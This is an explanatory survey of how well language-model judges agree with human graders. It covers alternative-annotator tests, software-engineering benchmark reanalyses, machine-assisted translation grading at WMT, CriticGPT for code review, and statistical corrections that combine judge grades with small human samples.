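Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten collections of human grades. Two of the models could not process images, so they were not tested on the two tasks that required it. The table shows how many models passed with a plain prompt.

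| Task | Human graders | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer star ratings from restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Label opinions of food, service and so on in reviews | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Answer yes-or-no questions about climate articles | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Score features of skin lesions in images | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Name the relationship between two words | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
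| Rate the quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Assess LLMs' emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Describe abstract pictures | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| Compare MT-Bench conversations | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Rate SummEval summaries | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 cases, but in only 2 of the 18 that involved judging text from a model (emotional support, MT-Bench and SummEval). Adding four graded examples to the prompt got two models past the threshold on SummEval, but no prompting method did so on MT-Bench.

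Failing the test doesn't prove that a judge is worse than people, because passing requires positive evidence that the judge is good enough. The MT-Bench sample had only 120 items and about two graders per item. Leaving one grader out usually left only one to compare with, and a single person's grades are noisy.

Results also varied within a task. On skin lesions, every model passed on color, but the models struggled with shape. For emotional support, every model passed on sensitivity, and every model failed on four of the other nine qualities. A company that tests only the overall grade could therefore approve a judge that fails on the quality the company cares about most.

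A poor judge can pass by giving most items the most common grade. The experts gave SummEval summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores for consistency and passed on that quality, although its scores across SummEval had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. It could have passed without being able to find the bad summaries. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare grades more weight in such cases.

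The choice of ε can also determine whether a model passes. In a check with four models, almost all passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. The test is also easier to pass when the human graders are weak, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well those graders agreed.

### Swapping one grade in a panel

The test needs the same people to grade every item, which is rare in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human grades for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares the panel's Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The judge passes if the panel's disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among people,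 it can fall to about 0.56 without the judge failing.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases. The count rises to 95 if a model needs to pass with only one of up to five prompting methods, but this gives it several chances. By that looser standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of its 20 collections and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Results varied widely by task. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness or on a task about loneliness where agreement between people had an alpha of 0.90.

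Passing the test also means little when the human grades are mostly noise. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement among the human graders, measured by alpha, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that threshold.

Both tests check whether a judge can replace one person, but many projects would use it to replace a whole panel. In the pass-or-fail example, a judge as good as one person is right 80% of the time, while the majority of three people is right 90% of the time.

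### Three software benchmarks reanalyzed

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, combined the grouping method of Elangovan and colleagues with a held-out-human baseline. They used three sets of human ratings from earlier studies of software engineering:

- 1,163 short summaries of what a piece of code does, with three ratings each
- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to code, with six ratings each
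- 124 pieces of Java code, with nine ratings each for readability

For each set, they took the grades of the judge that the original study had found to be best (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, respectively). They also ran three newer models with the original prompts. The table shows alpha over all items. The "held-out person" column compares each person with the median of the others, and the model columns compare each judge with the median of all the people.

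| Quality rated | Between people | Held-out person | Published judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
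| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The published judges scored below the held-out person in all nine rows. In two of those rows, the usual comparison, against how well people agree with one another, would have put the judge ahead. On why a change was made, GPT-4 scored 0.75, which is above the 0.69 that people scored with one another but below the held-out person's 0.78. On readability, Mistral Large was 0.05 ahead in the usual comparison but 0.12 behind the held-out person. These two rows are also the weakest evidence that the held-out person did better, since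 the first gap is only 0.03 and the second is not statistically significant.

The baseline rose least for code summaries because leaving out one person meant pooling only two, which removed little noise. This made the baseline easier to beat, but GPT-4-turbo still fell well short of it.

### The false advantage on disputed items

The judges seemed to beat people on some disputed items. On half of the commit messages, ratings of how well the message explained the reason for the change differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. On those messages, GPT-4 reached an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label, while people reached 0.40 with one another. But a held-out person scored 0.57, which removed most of GPT-4's lead, and the remaining difference was not significant. When He and colleagues used three of the six raters to identify the disputed messages and only the other three to measure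 agreement, GPT-4's average lead shrank to 0.03.

He and colleagues tested whether GPT-4-turbo's lead on code summaries was real. They held out one person's ratings, used the other two people's ratings to find disputed summaries, and scored the held-out person as if they were the judge. GPT-4-turbo kept its lead against this fairer baseline. On summaries whose content all three people had rated differently, it was 0.43 ahead of a held-out person in both languages.

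| Grader in the judge's place | Lead on Java | Lead on Python |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.26 | 0.30 |

An ordinary person looked even more "superhuman" than GPT-4-turbo. This is because the researcher chose items on which the original graders disagreed, which makes those graders look unreliable. If two people rate a summary 2 and 4, a third grader who gives it a 3 is closer to each of them than they are to each other. Any human or model whose grades weren't used to choose the items has this advantage.

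The same effect biases the comparison against the judge on unanimous items, so He and colleagues checked those too. When only the other raters determined which commit messages were clear, the held-out person's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what changed and to 0.76 for why, but GPT-4's alpha was still significantly lower. For readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on clear items halved and was no longer significant. The evidence that judges make mistakes on clear cases is therefore good for commit messages but weak for readability.

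### Why newer models brought no consistent gain

Claude Opus 4.8 beat the published judge in four of the nine rows, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat it in two. All three scored significantly below the held-out person in every row. Two systems that combine the verdicts of several AI agents scored above the human baseline on readability, though not significantly. But one of them scored −0.04 on why a change was made.

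This comparison somewhat favors the older judges. The original studies picked them as the best of several on the same data, which tends to inflate the winner's score, and chose prompts that suited them. Rewriting the prompts for Opus 4.8 might improve its results. The finding still matters to anyone who plans to put a newer model into an existing grading system and expects it to agree better with people.

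He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), that doesn't use pooled labels. It measures how far apart ratings are on the scale:

HCA = sum of w × (random distance − judge distance) / sum of w × (random distance − human distance)

Here, "random distance" is the average gap between people's ratings and those of a grader who ignores the text and draws scores at their usual frequencies. The weight w is larger for items on which people agree closely and zero for items on which they agree with one another no better than the random grader agrees with them. A score of 0 means the judge is as far from people's ratings as the random grader is, and 1 means it is as close to them as people are to one another.

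The three newer models scored between 0.75 and 0.80 on explaining why a change was made. All three scored below zero on the conciseness of Java summaries, but between 0.21 and 0.33 on the conciseness of Python summaries. The models may have applied a different standard from the people who rated the Java summaries, since a general inability to judge conciseness wouldn't explain the difference between the two languages. A clearer definition of conciseness in the prompt might fix this.

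### When the people are wrong

These tests all treat human grades as the target. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority label, or the average when the grades are numbers. If most people make the same mistake, a judge that copies it will score higher than one that gets the answer right. Comparing the judge with a held-out person doesn't reveal the problem, because that person usually makes the mistake too.

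Human agreement is a good substitute for correctness when people are usually right. Omar and colleagues checked this on images with known labels, which people identified correctly 94% of the time. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt they tested, nine were at least as accurate as people. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. People are much less reliable on harder material.

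Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found this problem in experts' own answers. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a specialist's solution. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. The researchers required numerical answers so that they could grade by comparing numbers, without a model judge that might add its own mistakes. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to fail several problems. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected version. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

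Each error in the answer key would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points. A model judge that solved the problems correctly would have looked unreliable, because it would have disagreed with the experts in exactly the cases where they were wrong. As models become more capable, it becomes less safe to assume that the human is right when they disagree.

The physicists could settle these disagreements because they could check a calculation step by step, but no such check exists for whether a story is enjoyable or a summary feels too long. If the grade is meant to predict what readers will think, agreement with readers is the right target, even if their reasons are poor.

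The model can't be assumed to be right either, since it may not know the answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on a Polish legal qualifying exam. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another model's grades for the exam answers differed substantially from the examiners' grades. Lack of legal knowledge is a plausible cause, though poor agreement alone can't prove it.

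A judge's average accuracy can hide its inability to solve hard problems. Suppose a judge grades 95% of answers correctly when it can solve the question, and 50% by guessing when it can't. If it can solve 80% of the questions in a test, it grades 86% of the answers correctly. On a harder test where it can solve only 40%, its accuracy falls to 68%. A good result on the first test is therefore weak evidence of how the judge will do on the second. A judge may also misgrade answers to problems it can solve. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to math problems it could solve by itself.

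Giving the judge a reference solution helps only if the solution is correct. Experts can find errors in the solution by reviewing the items where the judge and the reference disagree, as happened with the physics problems. They also have to check some items where the two agree, because both can be wrong in the same way.

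## People grading with machine help in translation and code review

A model judge that is too unreliable to replace a human grader may still help the grader by pointing out likely errors to check before deciding on a grade. Some of the best evidence on this comes from machine translation, because researchers in that field have compared grading methods for decades. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a large human evaluation every year, and most of the submitted systems now use language models.

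### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a form of error marking for professional translators. The grader highlights each error, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels it major or minor. A formula then turns the marks into a score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, proposed these weights:

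penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors

Minor punctuation errors count only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to mark counts 25. A perfect translation scores 0.

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to regrade human and machine translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation, ten for each text. Three professionals marked each segment, usually a sentence. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the same segments from 0 to 6. The table shows where the human translations ranked.

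| Human translation | WMT's own ranking | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, first | not graded | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, second | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, whichever method they used. The professionals who gave only a number ranked the human translations exactly as the MQM graders did, so the reversal seems to come mostly from hiring professionals.

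Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. But crowd workers are not the only graders who mark down free translations. The paraphrased German version, whose wording and sentence structure had been deliberately changed, came last in WMT's ranking, where the German graders were a mix of researchers and translators.

MQM also gives the reason for a score. Machine translations into German, for example, lost about four times as many points for mistranslation as human translations did, but only about twice as many for grammar.

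MQM is expensive because it uses professional translators, who cost more than crowd workers, and because a reliable ranking of systems needs many grades. Freitag and colleagues estimated that such a ranking takes 951 grades per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

### A cheaper way to mark errors

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler version of MQM that drops the error categories. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the grader marks each error as major or minor, then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. The researchers tested ESA and MQM on English–German translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation.

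| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per segment | 49 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Correlation between graders | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with own scores two months earlier | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| The same, using ranks (Kendall's tau) | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Planted errors marked | 76% | 56% |
| Planted errors that lowered the score | 78% | 86% |

The MQM graders also earned twice as much per hour, so an ESA grade cost only about 35% as much as an MQM grade.

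The agreement figures are harder to compare. For MQM, Kocmi and colleagues compared their own graders, who marked 0.53 errors per segment, with WMT's, who used different software and marked 3.37. Two groups of ESA graders also differed, marking 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment. Whether ESA graders are more self-consistent depends on the correlation used.

Graders marked individual errors very inconsistently with either method. When MQM graders marked the same texts again after two months, their new marks overlapped with the old ones in only 29% of cases. But much of this noise averages out across a system's translations. ESA and the new MQM grades each put about 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's original MQM grades.

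### Giving one grader every version of a text

A ranking can also change with how researchers divide the work among graders. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 MQM grades, with three professionals grading every translation. They then drew subsets of these grades to simulate many smaller studies that assigned texts to graders in different ways.

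They compared the simulated studies two at a time. A pair counted as stable only if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study went in the same direction in the second. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs that are stable. The test is strict because one reversal among 15 systems is enough to make a pair unstable.

For English–German, the probability roughly doubled when the same person graded every system's translation of a document, compared with assigning translations without such a rule. A strict grader then affects all the systems alike, as when the psychology students each rated every chatbot reply. Giving each grader an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less. It evens out general strictness, but not the extra strictness a grader may have about one kind of text, such as legal notices.

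This rule improves the ranking without any extra grades. Riley and colleagues also found that, with a fixed budget, grading more documents once each gave more stable rankings than grading half as many twice, as was the case in the science-question study described earlier. They also recommend giving graders equal workloads, which helped in English–German but hurt in English–Chinese.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. All the simulated studies for a language pair drew on the same six or seven graders, so a preference those graders shared would appear in every study.

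### Correcting a model's marks

Graders spend much of their time searching for errors, and a model can do a first search. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 marked likely errors in English–German translations. Professional translators then deleted wrong marks, added missing ones, changed severity ratings and chose the final score themselves. GPT-4 tended to mark too much, which the researchers preferred because deleting a false mark is faster than finding a missed error.

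| | Without machine marks | With machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per error mark | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Error marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Correlation between graders' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with own earlier scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Planted errors marked | 56% | 71% |
| Planted errors that lowered the score | 86% | 76% |

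The time per mark fell by more than half, mainly because GPT-4 supplied most of the marks. The time per segment, which determines the wage bill, fell by only 10%. Different people graded with and without the machine marks, so some of the differences in the table may be due to the graders themselves.

Skipping segments saves more time. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of them, and the graders added no marks to 88% of those. When Zouhar and colleagues gave the entire 24% a perfect score without using the human grades, only one pair of systems changed places in the ranking. Combined with the faster grading, skipping these segments would save about 32% of the graders' time, provided they take as long to grade as the others.

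They also estimate that about 2,000 grades made with machine marks rank the systems as reliably as 2,500 made without them. But they measured reliability by comparing parts of each data set with the whole, so a bias that affects every grade would not lower the measured reliability. GPT-4's marks with no human correction did about as well by this measure.

### Agreement from a shared suggestion

Graders who see the same suggestion may agree more because it pulls them toward the same answer, an effect called anchoring. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, two people who were each right 80% of the time agreed on 68% of the items. Suppose they now see verdicts from a model that is also right 80% of the time, and each person adopts its verdict on a random half of the items. Their agreement rises to 76%, but each is still right only 80% of the time. The accuracy of a majority vote among three such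 people falls from 90% to 85% because they now share some of the model's mistakes.

Zouhar and colleagues checked whether graders were just accepting GPT-4's marks. The graders changed as many marks at the end of the job as at the beginning, so they did not become more careless. They could still have relied on the marks too much from the start.

The researchers also planted nonsense in some translations, such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", and left it unmarked. Graders with machine marks found the nonsense more often than unaided graders did, so they were evidently still reading the text. They also became warier afterward, accepting 84% of GPT-4's marks in the document before the nonsense and 73% in the document after it.

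Those tests only cover errors that the model failed to mark. Testing whether graders accept false marks would have required planting some. When GPT-4 marked exactly one error in a segment, the graders deleted the mark 28% of the time and left the segment's marks unchanged 62% of the time. They may have been too trusting. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared models with skilled people on three marking tasks, including translation, and found that only about half of the models' marks were fully correct. However, a mark that isn't fully correct can still point to a real problem.

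There is better evidence that the machine marks helped. The assisted graders' scores matched WMT's original MQM grades more closely than unaided ESA scores did. The MQM graders had never seen GPT-4's marks, so anchoring on arbitrary suggestions could not have produced the closer match. The unaided graders had probably missed many errors, since WMT's graders marked about seven times as many. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) provides similar evidence. Experts edited a complete set of marks by another person or a machine, and the marks improved mostly because the experts found errors that the first pass had missed.

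Even useful machine marks can bias grading toward one system. Graders who saw GPT-4's marks ranked GPT-4's translations first, as GPT-4 did when grading alone, but WMT's MQM graders had put the human translation clearly first. Zouhar and colleagues warn of this bias and suggest using two different models to make the marks. Researchers could also have people grade a random sample without machine marks, then check whether the gaps between systems stay the same.

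### What WMT used in 2025 and 2026

WMT's 2025 evaluation used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The graders marked the errors themselves, but models helped choose which systems they graded. Because people couldn't grade every system, the organizers first combined two model judges with three trained scoring programs to choose about 18 per language pair.

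The automatic ranking was a poor guide to which system was best. It ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human graders placed it well below the top systems. Kocmi and colleagues note that some teams had used one of the judging methods as a reward in training, which could inflate their automatic scores.

The organizers also dropped the planted errors, which they considered expensive and unreliable. Checking whether graders rank the human translation first is no longer a good test of graders either, because the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translations surpassed the human one on accuracy, and that MQM, ESA and its own method ranked the systems differently. The choice of method can therefore matter when systems are close.

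WMT used ESA again in 2026. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 graded items and 561,481 error marks across 48 systems. The organizers apparently also began showing graders several translations side by side, judging by the title of their report, "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", as listed in *Pearmut* (2026), a paper describing a grading tool.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this format with professional translators grading English–Japanese translations.

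| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Average gap between two graders (out of 100) | Average gap between a grader's own two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Showing three translations on the same screen cut grading time by 31%, because graders read the source text once for all three. GPT-4's marks saved about a third as much time per segment, though the languages and graders were different. Graders agreed somewhat more with each other, but their consistency with their own grades did not clearly change. A translation scored slightly lower when it appeared with a stronger one, but shuffling which systems appear together spreads that effect across them. This method also avoids influencing graders with a model's opinion.

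Machine marks may be more useful now than in 2024, because models have become better at finding errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that its best model-based evaluator located translation errors as well as experts did, at about a twentieth of the cost. Graders would have fewer marks to correct, but they may also stop checking for mistakes if they rarely find any.

### Critiques for people reviewing code

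Code review is a stronger test of machine help because researchers can plant a bug and know what a reviewer should find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this method at OpenAI to test CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to quote passages of code and explain what is wrong with them.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They also had to check that an existing model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, much as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT.

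For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote their own reviews. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. In the assisted version, they started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Other contractors judged the results without knowing who or what had written them.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than people did. The table covers different code, with bugs that ChatGPT made on its own and that a person had already noticed.

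| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to a review by a person alone | | 63% | 60% |
| Coverage of serious problems | Lowest | Higher | About the same as CriticGPT |
| Invented problems and trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |

Adding a person to CriticGPT therefore did not noticeably improve coverage. The person mainly removed false alarms, which matters if each one sends a programmer looking for a bug that doesn't exist. If an assisted review also takes close to 50 minutes, removing false alarms this way uses a lot of the reviewer's time.

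In one of McAleese and colleagues' examples, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would pass. CriticGPT identified this security flaw but overstated the seriousness of other issues in the same code.

CriticGPT caught more bugs than human reviewers partly because it wrote more. A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the bug, but also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. In the training data, model critiques averaged 310 tokens (word pieces) and human critiques averaged 126. McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer bugs mainly because their reviews were short, and less because they lacked knowledge or the bugs were difficult. Paying people to write longer reviews might have narrowed the gap.

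### Testing the critic against known answers

Anchoring can't explain CriticGPT's success with planted bugs, because a critique either identifies the known bug or doesn't. It is a bigger concern in another experiment by McAleese and colleagues, which used ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in such an answer, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person graded "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

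The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped people notice flaws. CriticGPT had picked out suspicious answers for the first group, so more of those answers may already have been bad. The contractors had also read an argument against each answer before judging it. Having other people grade the same answers without the critiques would remove the first problem. Adding some deliberately false critiques would show how often people accept a convincing but wrong objection.

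McAleese and colleagues also tested directly whether critiques made people more accurate. They gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, where one solution had passed the official tests and the other had failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution did not improve their accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

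The researchers suspect the comparison was unfair to the critic. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to find solutions to problems this hard, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. They also used an early version of the critic, without the search for better critiques that CriticGPT later used, so a current model might help more.

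## Correcting a model judge with a small human sample

Graders who start from a model's marks still have to read nearly every output. It is cheaper to have a model judge grade everything and people grade a small random sample. The researcher uses the sample to estimate how far off the judge's average is, then adjusts the result by that amount. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory of such corrections. For a simple average, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey statistics.

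### The judge's average plus a correction

To estimate a chatbot's pass rate, the researcher calculates

estimate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) over the sample

Suppose the judge passes 62% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200 answers, the judge passes 126 (63%) and people pass 110 (55%). The human pass rate is 8 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

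The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. If the judge is 10 points too lenient, its average is 10 points too high, but the expected gap in a random sample (human score minus judge score) is −10 points, which cancels the error. The correction works whether the leniency comes from a bias toward long answers, self-preference or something else. However, the sample has to contain outputs of the model under test. On the Remote Labor Index, calibration on older agents' work did not carry over to newer models.

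Any one sample can still miss by chance. If people grade n outputs and the judge alone grades another N, the size of the random error is given by

variance = (variance of the gap) / n + (variance of the judge's grades) / N

The second term is small because N is large. Without the judge, the variance of the estimate would be the variance of the human grades divided by n. The correction therefore helps when the gap varies less than the human grades do. If a judge scored every text exactly one point too high, the gap would have no variance, and a single human grade would be enough to correct it. Inconsistent mistakes take far more human grades to correct, even if they average out to zero.

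### What 200 human grades are worth

Suppose people would pass half of a chatbot's answers, and the judge agrees with them on 85%. Its mistakes are balanced, so it is too lenient as often as it is too strict. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance of the human grades is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap is 0 for 85% of the answers and +1 or −1 for the rest, so its variance is 0.15. With 200 human grades and 10,000 further answers that only the judge has graded, the standard errors are

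people alone: √(0.25 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

with the correction: √(0.15 / 200 + 0.25 / 10,000) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

People working alone would need about 323 grades to reach 2.8 points, so the 200 grades do the work of 323.

This version relies on the judge a little too much. A later refinement gives the judge's grades a weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = λ × judge's average over all outputs + average of (human grade − λ × judge's grade) over the sample

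With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 the judge has no effect. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the second term removes whatever bias the first adds. In the example, the best λ is about 0.69. It lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, which makes the estimate from 200 human grades as precise as one from 385 human grades without the judge. The 95% margin of error falls from 6.9 points with people alone to 5.0.

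Collecting more than 10,000 judge grades would add almost nothing. An unlimited number would raise the 385 only to 392, and just 1,000 would give 338.

### Why the gain depends on correlation

With unlimited judge grades, the only error left comes from the human sample. If σ_h² is the variance of the human grades, σ_j² the variance of the judge's grades and cov their covariance, then

variance = (σ_h² − 2λ × cov + λ² × σ_j²) / n

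This is smallest when λ = cov / σ_j². Substituting that value, and writing ρ for the correlation between the two sets of grades, gives

variance = σ_h² × (1 − ρ²) / n

The mean of n human grades alone has a variance of σ_h² / n. Dividing this by the variance of the corrected estimate, σ_h²(1 − ρ²) / n, gives the gain in effective sample size, 1 / (1 − ρ²). This is the maximum gain, and it is somewhat smaller when the number of judge grades is limited. Here ρ² is the share of the variation in human grades that the judge can predict, and people still have to measure the rest.

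When half of the answers pass and the judge's errors are balanced, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus 1.

| Agreement with people | ρ | Largest gain | 200 human grades are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 1.10 | 220 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.33 | 267 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1.96 | 392 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.78 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.26 | 1,053 |

Raising agreement from 85% to 95% therefore helps much more than raising it from 65% to 75%. Without the weight, using a judge with less than 75% agreement would make the estimate worse than leaving the judge out.

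For pass-or-fail grades, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method using the same random sample and the same judge grades has lower variance than the weighted version.

### Savings on real data

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied the method to evaluating AI models. They took 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 chatbots, hid most of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge all the pairs. They estimated each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses, using the same kind of formula as reward models, and corrected that calculation in the same way as an average. The effective sample size rose by 20% to 25% with this judge and by 20% to 35% with others. The estimated ranking also came closer to the ranking from all the votes.

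The gain was about 50% for measuring the accuracy of image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. In that case, each classifier's confidence in its own answers replaced the judge's grades.

The weight mattered in a third test, on models that predict how mutations affect a protein. The original method did worse than ignoring the predictions, while the weighted method gained about 50%. When predictions are useless, the weight falls to about zero, and the researcher loses only the effort of producing them.

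Whether these gains justify the effort depends on what a human grade costs. In the worked example, the judge saves 185 human grades, or about $93 at the 50 cents that an MT-Bench vote cost. Judging 10,000 pairs with a model costs about $10 to $150 at the prices quoted earlier, so an expensive judge could cost more than it saves. Using such a judge on only 1,000 pairs would be wiser.

The potential savings look larger for professional work, where each GDPval comparison cost about $86, but the judge was weaker. If ties are ignored, its 65.7% agreement with professionals implies a ρ of about 0.31, so it could replace at most about a tenth of the human grades. That would save up to about $17,000 of the $170,000 cost of grading one model, provided there were many more deliverables for the judge to grade.

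### The factor-of-two limit

Researchers most want help grading new models, which may be better than any available judge, but an uncorrected judge can seriously misrank such models. Dorner and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers, where the judge's own answers serve as the key. If several new models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong, each extra correct answer counts as a mistake and the best model comes last. In a partly artificial test on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, they used GPT-4's answers to grade Claude Sonnet and improved versions of it, made by replacing some of Claude's wrong answers with right ones. The ranking was badly distorted, even though GPT-4 was 84% accurate.

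A judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can still score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is certain to be right only if their scores are more than 30 points apart. Even at 99% agreement, the scores would have to be more than 2 points apart.

The correction fixes the bias, but there is a limit to how many human grades it saves. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the correct grades at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. The gain is then at most 2, so the researcher needs at least half as many human grades as before, however many judge grades are available.

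They prove this by writing ρ² as a function of the model's pass rate and the judge's accuracy, then using calculus to check every point where the function could reach its maximum. If the judge's grades correlate positively with the correct ones, a simpler argument works by counting mistakes.

If a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, at most half of the answers it marks as failures are real failures. Suppose the model fails 10 of 100 answers, so the judge makes at least 10 mistakes. If the judge catches eight of the failures, it misses two, and at least eight of its mistakes are false alarms. More generally, if it catches c failures, it misses 10 − c and raises at least c false alarms.

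For such a judge, ρ² is at most the share of its fail verdicts that are correct times the share of real failures it catches. The first share is at most a half and the second is at most 1, so ρ² is at most a half.

The table shows four judges that each make exactly 10 mistakes on those 100 answers. All four have 90% agreement with the correct grades.

| Failures caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Largest gain |
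|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

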